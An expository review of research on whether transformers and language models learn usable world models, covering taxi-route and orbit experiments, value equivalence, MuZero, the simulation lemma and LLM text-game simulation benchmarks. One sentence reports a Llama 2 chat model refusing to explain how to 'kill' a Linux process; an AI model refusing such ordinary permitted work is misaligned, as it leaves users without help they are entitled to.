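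The evidence is much thinner for large language models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that the hidden process in the earlier experiments dictated the entire toy language, and proposes a harder test: hiding a variable with eight states in text that otherwise reads naturally. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches the activations of large pretrained models for simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of the triangle. Many candidates could be spurious, because a group of units that each cover part of some ordinary variable can also form a simplex. Only one cluster had support both from predicting the text and from intervening on the activations, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Belief states are hard to find partly because a hidden process behind ordinary language would have vastly more states than a network has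 activations, so any belief state would have to be heavily compressed.

### Does a good navigator have a good map?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that checking whether a model's moves are legal is a weak test of whether it tracks the state of a game. They imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 does not track the board at all, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full.

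Their alternative compares longer continuations and tests for two properties, which they call compression and distinction. Compression means that the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Distinction means that when two sequences lead to different states, the model accepts some continuation after one and rejects it after the other.

They applied both tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The training data did not include the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks.

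| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (perfect = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, recall (perfect = 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes when random legal turns replace 10% of choices | 8% | 100% |
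| Valid routes when they replace 75% of choices | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but its performance collapsed once something pushed it off those routes. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk network generated. The reconstructed map contained streets in physically impossible directions, and they concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the real one.

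The same gap appeared in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually allowed different further clues after each set.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi case by looking inside the random-walk network, and they found a good map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination, the network usually chose the correct turn from the new position. When they injected an intersection and a turn, the correct resulting intersection became the most active one for 77% of streets.

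They argue that the network fails because it sometimes loses track of which intersection the taxi is at. It represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, which is very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can become stronger. The network then predicts a turn that would be legal at the other intersection but not at the current one.

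Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, including 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The network had the correct intersection in every case, so the failures arose later, during the continuation. Continuously strengthening the signal for the true position raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

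So it seems to have been wrong to infer a bad map from this network's bad routes, although a planner that used its predictions would still get bad routes. For the network trained on shortest routes, the original conclusion looks right, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. Shortest routes leave out most of what a driver could do, and the loss decomposition implies that training does not correct predictions about turns that nobody takes.

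To predict routes, the taxi network has to track how its drivers behave as well as the map. Its routes meander and overshoot, as random walks do. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that adjusts this tendency, from extreme wandering to nearly the shortest path, and a separate "compass" that represents which way the destination lies. Without the compass, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

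### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied sequences generated by well-known rules. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. To test whether the network had learned something like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on examples of the force and examined its predictions for the rest. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and so can't be inferred from the recorded positions, so they included two known force values from each test system, which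 left only the distance to vary. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions.

The formulas were nonsense, and each sample of solar systems produced a different one. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. With a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses, the same program found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues also gave three general-purpose models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ten force values per solar system and asked for the others. The results were mostly poor, but the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and they tested only five systems.

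*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and each bin was a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as unrelated. It learned only roughly which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

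Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from piling up. What the network encoded depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force almost exactly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian, after Isaac Newton, who explained those orbits decades later.

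The Keplerian network predicted future positions more accurately, since fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. The ellipse is a good latent state for forecasting undisturbed orbits, the only kind in the training data. It would be less useful for predicting what happens when a rocket engine fires. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian kind of model would cope with situations far outside its training data, though they didn't test that.

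Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tend to treat different boards as the same if they allow the same next moves. After brief further training to output the board, a network often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They took this as a sign that the network recovers only as much of the board as it needs to predict the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. But that network also had a detailed map, and the grouping even helped, because the network could briefly confuse two such intersections and still make a legal turn. Grouping by legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the rest of the state.

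### Training for states and rules

If next-token training only sometimes yields a usable state, one can train for it directly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a second training task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next hidden state (the activations of its final layer) from the current hidden state and the next token.

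They prove that if a model does both tasks perfectly, its hidden state must be a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. The hidden state gives the probabilities for the next token, then the hidden state and that token together give the next hidden state, and so on to the end of the text. These steps use no other information about the past, so the hidden state must already contain everything relevant to the prediction. A plain transformer doesn't have to keep all of this in its hidden state, because it can look back at earlier tokens.

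On the random-walk taxi data, the extra task raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under heavy random detours from 85% to 95%. A transformer trained to predict several tokens at once also reached 95%, but without the gain in compression. The benefit for ordinary language has been small so far. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, but next-token prediction became slightly worse. The theorem assumes perfect training, and these results suggest that real training achieves only part of the theorem's result.

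Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, went further and extracted explicit rules. STRIPS, a long-established notation for planning problems, lists for each action the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action makes true or false. In the drawer game, "take lamp" requires an open drawer with a lamp in it, makes "the player has the lamp" true, and makes "the lamp is in the drawer" false.

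Researchers trained transformers on sequences of actions from five kinds of puzzle, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. To recover the puzzles' rules, they used the trained network to determine which facts held after each action in the training sequences, and recorded what each action required and changed. An ordinary planning program could then use the rules to solve new problems.

The rules extracted from a network sometimes worked better than the network itself. In the block puzzle, one standard transformer judged 99% of its training sequences correctly, but only 24% of sequences up to four times as long. The rules extracted from its behaviour on the short sequences solved every planning problem. A transformer whose attention favours the most recent relevant action judged 99.8% of the long sequences correctly.

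This is the clearest case of a sequence model yielding transitions that a planner can use, but the training data made the task much easier. About half of the actions in the data were impossible, and each action was labeled as possible or impossible. Special actions at the start and end of each sequence showed which facts were true at those points, so the researchers had also supplied the list of facts worth tracking. Ordinary documents rarely provide any of this. People seldom write down what they couldn't do, and there is no agreed list of facts for a novel or a conversation. *State-Space Modeling in Natural Language* tries to do without such a list by having a language model write the latent state as a short description, such as how far a disease has progressed according to a patient's clinical notes, but its experiments are preliminary.

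## What does planning require of a world model?

The planning program that solved the block puzzles worked from complete rules. A planner that relies on a neural network has only the network's predictions. It compares rollouts of many different action sequences and chooses the best one. For this to work:

- The network has to take the action as an input, so that the planner can change the action and compare the results.
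- It has to be accurate even for actions that are rare in the data, since the best action may be one of them.
- It has to be accurate about whatever makes one outcome better than another.
- Its errors have to stay small over a long rollout.
- The network or a separate program has to estimate rewards or values, so that the planner can rank the outcomes.

A network that does all this well enough to rank the available actions correctly is a control-relevant world model. Next-token training optimizes a different objective, and it meets some of these requirements much better than others.

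### Common actions and rare ones

A predictor that doesn't receive the current action can only forecast what usually happens next. As Zhu points out, it implicitly averages over the actions people tended to take in the data. In the long lamp log, where one player in five opens the drawer, such a predictor gives a lamp on the next screen a probability of 0.1. That forecast is correct, but a player deciding whether to open the drawer needs the probability of a lamp after opening it, which is 0.5.

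Text often includes the action. A terminal log contains the commands, so a network that reads "open drawer" before predicting the reply has the action as an input, even though nobody designed it that way, and using this input lowers the loss. Other text omits the action, as when a shop's records list each week's sales but not the prices the manager set. A network trained on those records learns only the average effect of the manager's habits. Even when the text includes the action, somebody chose it for reasons that may also affect the result, so it isn't the same as do(a), an action that a planner sets from outside.

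Rare actions are a bigger problem because the loss gives them little weight. If one player in 10,000 types "take lamp" while the drawer is closed, assigning the game's true reply a probability of 0.01 instead of 1 raises the average loss by only 0.0005 nats per game.

But the planner considers every command, even rare ones, and picks the one with the highest predicted score, so it tends to pick bad commands whose scores the network overestimates. If the network wrongly predicts that the drawer will open automatically, it assigns 4 points to typing "take lamp" immediately and 3.5 to opening the drawer first. The planner types "take lamp", has to open the drawer anyway, and scores 2.5 points on average.

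### One token in two hundred

In a hypothetical example, an agent that shops online receives a 200-token page each time it tries to buy something, and one of those tokens indicates whether the purchase succeeded. The page is fully predictable from what came before, but two models both predict it imperfectly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 199 other tokens | 0 | 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 |
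| Probability given to the correct decisive token | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Loss on the decisive token | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Total loss in nats | 0.69 | 9.96 |

Model A's loss is about 14 times lower. If we sample whole pages, it gets every token right half the time, while Model B does so about once in 21,000 attempts. But suppose the agent has two payment cards, only one of which works. Model A gives success a probability of 0.5 with either card, so a planner that uses it can only pick at random. Model B gives 0.99 for the working card and 0.01 for the other, so its planner picks the right one.

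The two measures conflict only because both models are imperfect. A model with the lowest possible loss would predict all 200 tokens correctly. Further training of Model A would concentrate on the decisive token, since all of its remaining loss is there. The conflict matters when a model lacks the capacity or data to get everything right, or when the decisive token is harder to learn than the rest of the page.

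Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem and looked for it in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure run. They collected 1,000 transition models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared each model's likelihood (how probable it made recorded transitions) with the reward a planner earned with it. Planners tended to earn more with models that had higher likelihood on expert trajectories, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the full range of situations.

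They also took a pole-balancing model whose planner earned 176 points and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Changing only the final layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This was a deliberate attack, so it proves that such models exist but not that ordinary training often produces them. However, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a later survey, reported that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

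One remedy is to give more weight to the transitions that matter. Lambert and colleagues did this for transitions close to an expert's path, and their planner learned the pole task from less data. But this requires knowing the expert's path in advance, and finding a good path is much of the reason to plan. When they trained a model only on points very close to that path, the planner did worse, because the model was unreliable as soon as the cart strayed from it.

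### Predicting only what affects value

A more principled approach is to define a good model by the values it produces. Planning methods commonly evaluate a policy $\pi$ through the Bellman update, which takes a guess $v$ at the value of each state and improves it by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. The expectation in the update is over the policy's action $a$ and the next state $s'$.

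In a larger version of the lamp game, an open drawer can contain a lamp, worth 9 points after the cost of taking it, or a candlestick, worth 4.5, or nothing. The desk drawer still contains a lamp half the time and nothing otherwise. The correct update for opening it is $-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 3.5$. A model that always predicts a candlestick is wrong about the contents every time, but it gives the same update, $-1 + 4.5 = 3.5$, so it is equivalent to the correct model for this policy and these values.

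If candlesticks become worthless, the second model's update drops to $-1$ while the correct update stays at 3.5. Each new policy or value function can rule out wrong models this way. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true dynamics are equivalent for all policies and all functions.

They also prove that maximum-likelihood training, which includes next-token training, can miss a value-equivalent model that the network can represent. This happens when the network is too limited to represent the true dynamics, so training produces a compromise across everything in the data. In experiments, they trained deliberately limited models on data from random actions. Value-equivalent training generally led to better policies than maximum likelihood in a four-room maze, a catching game and the pole task.

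The best-known system of this kind is older than the principle. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which has three learned parts:

1. A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a proposed action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state.
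3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each possible action.

A tree search applies the dynamics function repeatedly to explore different sequences of actions. To train the system, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the model five steps along recorded games and adjusted all three parts to match the rewards, the later results and the actions that the search had preferred. MuZero never has to reconstruct the board or the screen from its hidden state, yet it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) later showed that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a value-equivalence loss.

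MuZero's learned model is still less accurate for unfamiliar actions. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games and used the learned models to predict the rewards of various policies. The predictions were generally too inaccurate for this purpose, and they got worse as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The agents played well anyway, partly because the search favours actions to which the learned policy assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions. However, favouring them also limits how far planning can improve on the learned policy.

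A value-equivalent model is also less general. If it treats lamps and candlesticks as the same, it cannot be used for a later task that depends on the difference. Next-token training, by contrast, uses no information about goals, so it gives the word "succeeded" no more weight than any other token. But the same network can serve planners with very different goals, provided it has learned the details each of them needs.

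### Scores for the predicted outcomes

MuZero learns to predict rewards because its training data includes a score. Next-token training can likewise teach a language model to predict scores that appear in text, as when a game prints the score after each command. Most documents contain no score, so a planner needs another way to score the text that a language model predicts, such as a separately trained reward model.

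Developers already use reward models to turn language models into assistants. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) extends the idea of objective mismatch to this process. The reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, the language model learns to earn a high reward, and developers then judge the result with other tests. Improvement on one of these measures may not carry over to the others. The reward models of the time agreed with people's choices in at most 60% to 75% of new cases. The paper also mentions a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

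They discuss next-token prediction only briefly. They write that it has its own mismatch, because nearly all tests score a whole output while the loss is computed on single tokens. They consider this less pressing because people treat the reward in reinforcement learning, but not the next-token loss, as a direct measure of performance. But anyone who chose a language world model for planning by its loss would be treating the loss as such a measure, and would choose Model A in the shopping example.

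### Small errors over many steps

Even a model that is nearly right at each step can be badly wrong about the long run. A result called the simulation lemma limits how wrong. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the model's largest one-step error in total variation, which is the most that its probability for any set of next states can differ from the true probability. If the rewards are known exactly, the value of any policy under the model differs from its true value by at most

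$$|V^{\pi} - \hat{V}^{\pi}| \le \frac{\gamma\, e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the lemma with an error equal to $2e$ and divides by two, which gives the same result.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and at most 1 point per step, the highest possible value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. If $e = 0.001$, the model puts at most 0.1% of the probability in the wrong place at each step. Misplaced probability can change the value of the future by at most 100 points, so after discounting by one step, the error is at most $0.99 \times 0.001 \times 100 = 0.099$ points. The same error can occur at every later step, so the discounted sum is at most 100 times as large, or 9.9 points.

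This overstates the damage somewhat, because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. Lobel and Parr derive the best possible bound, which for known rewards is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

| One-step error $e$ | Original bound | Best possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |

The values are for $\gamma = 0.99$, so an error above 100 is impossible and the original bound is useless in the last row. The best possible bound is exact in a simple case. An agent stays in one state forever and receives 1 point per step, but the model predicts a small chance, $e$, of moving at each step to a state with no reward and no exit. With $e = 0.001$, the agent's state has a value of 91 points under the model, but its true value is 100.

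A planner can lose up to twice as much, since the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that the planner picks. For a model that is 99.9% right at every step, that is up to 18 points out of 100. Reward errors are much less harmful, since an estimate that is off by 0.001 at every step changes the value by at most 0.1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the transition term grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Planning over a shorter horizon therefore helps a lot. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same one-step transition error distorts the value by at most 0.09 points out of 10.

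By Pinsker's inequality, $e$ is at most the square root of half the extra next-token loss, so guaranteeing $e = 0.001$ requires an extra loss of no more than 0.000002 nats for an entire observation. This limit would have to hold after every history and action, but training minimizes an average over the log. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the limit hold everywhere. Its proof writes the error in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path of the policy under evaluation, so errors elsewhere don't matter. But that policy may reach situations that are rare in the log, and the 2022 survey gives a version of the lemma with an additional term for the difference between that policy and the one that produced the log.

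The lemma is a worst-case guarantee, and a model can support good plans even when its error is far too large for the lemma to guarantee them. In the shopping example, Model A has a total variation error of 0.5 and Model B has one above 0.9999, because Model B nearly always gets some word on the page wrong. The lemma therefore ranks Model A higher, as does the loss. Because the lemma has to hold even if any wrong word could lose the agent all its future reward, it is far too pessimistic about minor errors such as a wrong adjective.

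One can instead measure how far the predicted state is from the true one, so that small mistakes count less than large ones. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound based on this distance for environments without randomness, but it holds only if discounting shrinks differences faster than the environment and the policy enlarge them. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a fixed sequence of actions, the bound no longer applies if differences can grow by 2% per step, since $0.99 \times 1.02$ is more than 1. Small differences can grow quickly in a terminal session, where one wrong character in a file name can make every later command fail.

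### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent can't simply learn good actions without a world model. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is either a sequence of one or more steps to complete in order, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

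The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show that one can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability of a particular transition. For a transition with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and 0.011 if it can handle depth 5,001.

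The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible alternatives. Suppose the lamp game refills its drawer at random after every opening. We ask the agent to find a lamp either at most $k$ times in 100 openings or more than $k$ times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and "at most $k$" when $k$ is large. If it switches when $k$ is around 50, we can infer from its choices alone that the chance of a lamp is about one half.

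The requirement for several steps is essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for immediate results. To get a lamp on the next screen, an agent only needs to know that opening the drawer is better than leaving, which is true whether the chance of a lamp is 50% or 5%. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond fully observed environments and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a world model.

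This is compatible with value equivalence, which allows an agent to plan well with a model that is wrong about most things. The model only has to be right for the goals the agent can pursue, but if their range is very wide, it has to be right about nearly everything. Richens and colleagues note that even an agent with wide-ranging goals may know little about very unlikely transitions if it has imperfect competence or a limited horizon.

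The theorem doesn't show that pretraining produces a world model, because it assumes an agent that is already competent. A base model that imitates the lamp log leaves immediately in four games out of five, whatever the planner's goal. Further training may make a language model competent at long tasks, and the theorem then gives some reason to expect that its policy contains a model of the environment. But the theorem doesn't show whether that model of the environment came from pretraining or the later training.

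The theorem also doesn't imply that anyone can plan with the model by asking it for the next observation. The theorem extracts probabilities from choices between goals, and a network that chooses well might still predict poorly when prompted. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

### Predicting tokens or predicting representations

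Yann LeCun has long argued that a world model should not try to predict observations in full, because most details of a scene, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and irrelevant to any decision. He proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a representation, that can leave out these details. A second network then predicts the representation of what comes next.

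In the shopping example, an ideal encoder would keep the result of the purchase and drop most of the other 199 tokens. It is hard to make an encoder keep the right information. Zhu describes the extreme case, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every observation the same representation, so the next representation is perfectly predictable but contains no information. Some systems prevent collapse by forcing representations to spread out, but these representations can still omit whether the card worked. Zhu's standard for planning is "control sufficiency", which means that an agent given only the representation can do as well as one given the entire history.

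Predicting tokens avoids collapse because the targets are fixed, so the network can't make its task easier by changing them. A planner can also read a predicted word such as "declined" directly, but it needs another trained component to interpret a predicted representation. Text also leaves out most of the detail that LeCun objects to predicting, since people don't describe every leaf. The case for predicting representations is therefore stronger for video than for text, though long web pages and program logs also contain plenty of detail that no planner needs.

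Experiments with images support parts of both positions. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky et al., 2026) modified Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined trajectories, to predict the next representation instead of reconstructing the image. On four navigation tasks that require memory, the new agent clearly outperformed the original at the same size and with the same amount of experience. On standard control tasks, the two were about equal. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the agent matched the current representation instead of the next one, so predicting ahead seems to have helped. However, the model also learns to predict rewards, which pushes it to keep information that matters for decisions, so predicting representations alone might work less well.

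*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Parisot, Fernandez Pradier et al., 2026) compared models that predict images as discrete tokens with models that predict continuous colour values. One test environment was a small Pac-Man game with three randomly moving ghosts, where every predicted step could be checked against the game's rules. The token models needed less training to produce long sequences without an illegal step, and most of the difference came from the ghosts. After a fairly short training run, about 86% of the rollouts from a model that generated one token at a time, always choosing the most probable, stayed legal for 64 steps. The comparison doesn't directly test LeCun's proposal, because the continuous models predicted colours rather than learned representations.

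Legal predictions can still have the wrong probabilities. Parisot and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly and compared the predicted ghost positions with the true distribution. After the longest training run, the total variation distance was 0.30 for the model that generated one token at a time and 0.67 for a token model that filled in the whole image over several passes. The two continuous models scored 0.33 and 0.34, closer to the true distribution than the second token model, even though their predictions broke the rules more often. Always taking the most probable token produced legal rollouts most often, but it gives only one future for the ghosts. A planner that uses only that future can't distinguish a safe corridor from one where a ghost appears 40% of the time.

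## How well do language models predict environments described in text?

A language model is fairly easy to test as a transition model in a text game, because a program computes the right answer. The tester gives the model a situation and an action, then compares its prediction with what the game does.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4, one of the strongest models of its time. Its benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 small games about everyday and scientific tasks, such as mixing paint or getting bathwater to the right temperature. GPT-4 received the complete state of a game as a structured list of objects and their properties, an action, and usually the game's rules, and had to output the complete next state. Nothing was hidden, so GPT-4 did not have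 to guess, for example, what was in a closed drawer.

Wang and colleagues distinguished action-driven changes from environment-driven ones. If a player turns on a sink that has a cup in it, the sink switching on is an action-driven change. The cup then fills with water whatever the player does next, because the tap is running, so that change is environment-driven. On transitions where something changed, GPT-4's best accuracy was 77.1% for action-driven changes and 49.7% for environment-driven ones. When it had to predict both in one step, its best score was 59.9%. Without the rules, it got at most 24.4% of the environment-driven changes right.

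Most of GPT-4's errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as predicting a temperature that rises by a fixed amount at every step. When GPT-4 predicted action-driven and environment-driven changes together, it also tended to leave environment-driven properties unchanged, including some that it predicted correctly on their own. This would be a problem for a planner, because actions are often chosen for the changes that follow from them, as when an agent turns on a tap to get water.

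Four of the researchers took the test on the five games where GPT-4 had done worst. Within each game, they tried to include equal numbers of transitions that GPT-4 had predicted correctly and incorrectly. This put GPT-4's average at 49%, while the researchers averaged 80%. Because of how the transitions were chosen, the gap is not an estimate for ordinary transitions. But the researchers must have solved at least about 60% of the transitions that GPT-4 missed, so most of those were predictable from the information given.

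Wang and colleagues also warned that errors accumulate over longer simulations. If each step is right with probability 0.599, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is $0.599^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They concluded that language models were not yet reliable simulators.

### Predicting the next observation

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with newer models and added fine-tuning. They used five environments:

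- ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves objects.
- SciWorld, a group of rooms for school science experiments.
- TextWorld, the generator of text games introduced earlier.
- WebShop, an imitation online shop where an agent has to buy a product that fits a request.
- StableToolBench, where the model has to produce the output of a software tool, such as a list of a country's banks.

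For training data, the researchers had GPT-4o play 40,000 trajectories in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop, and kept both the failures and the successes. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 single requests and responses from a public dataset. They then fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's replies. They also prompted several finished models to do the same, with either no examples or three.

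A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the real observation and correctly indicated whether the agent had completed its task. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 44 | 46 | 8 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 57 | 49 | 14 | 65 | 0 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35 | 13 | 9 | 46 | 0 |
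| GPT-5, three examples | 67 | 49 | 44 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65 | 57 | 18 | 59 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77 | 73 | 49 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 71 | 79 | 49 |

The small fine-tuned model beat every prompted model in every environment, but some of the gap has little to do with understanding the environment. Exact matching treats any difference in wording as an error, and TextWorld describes the same thing in many ways. When an agent examined a door in one game, the real reply was "it is what it is, a wooden door". The world model wrote that the door looked well-built, which counts as an error even though the difference doesn't affect the game. GPT-5's score in TextWorld rose from 9% to 44% with three examples. Three examples contain little information about the contents of a new game, so most of that gain probably came from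 learning the style of the replies.

Another part of the gap comes from rules that are hard to guess from ordinary English. In ALFWorld, if an agent at a bed types "Take pillow 1", the game replies that nothing happens, because it accepts only "take pillow 1 from bed 1". A reader would expect the agent to be holding a pillow. The fine-tuned model had been trained on thousands of such failures and predicted this one correctly.

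Li and colleagues' near-perfect scores also depend on the world model's prompt, which in ALFWorld and SciWorld described the starting state, including facts hidden from the agent. One ALFWorld prompt, for example, lists the sponge and pencil inside a closed drawer. (The description isn't always right. In the published SciWorld example, the kitchen entry repeats the bathroom's description, apparently by mistake.) So the 99.9% measures how well the model applies known rules to a known household and tracks what the agent has moved, not how well it infers hidden facts.

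The other three environments had no such description. A WebShop model that has never seen the shop's full catalogue has to make up search results. In StableToolBench, one request was for the codes of Japanese banks, and the world model returned four banks that aren't in the real list. More training on the environment's rules won't fix this kind of error, because the answer is in a database.

### Playing inside the model

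An agent that practises or plans inside a world model relies on rollouts, not single predictions. To test them, Li and colleagues let an agent play a whole task inside the fine-tuned world model. They then replayed its actions in the real environment, regardless of what the real environment displayed, and checked whether the task was complete. Their consistency ratio compares this with the agent's success when it plays in the real environment from the start:

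$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate in the real environment}}$$

Seven agents took part, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are their average success rates with the fine-tuned Qwen world model.

| Environment | Real environment | Inside the world model | Replayed actions | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
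| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

In WebShop, the model predicts 79% of observations exactly. If errors were independent and any error ruined the task, the chance of completing ten steps would be $0.79^{10}$, or about 0.09. The observed ratio is much higher, at 0.67. For TextWorld, the same calculation gives 0.03, and the observed ratio is 0.92.

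Many errors don't affect the task. A replayed action works if it suits the real environment, even if the model described the previous screen badly. For example, an agent that clicks on the right size and colour will buy the right shirt even if the model got the other products on the page wrong. Errors also aren't independent, since some kinds of page are much harder to predict than others. When Li and colleagues started GPT-4o's WebShop tasks from real search results, its consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, because most of the damage had come from search results the model invented. The multiplication that Wang and colleagues used is therefore too pessimistic about how useful a model will be, much like the simulation lemma.

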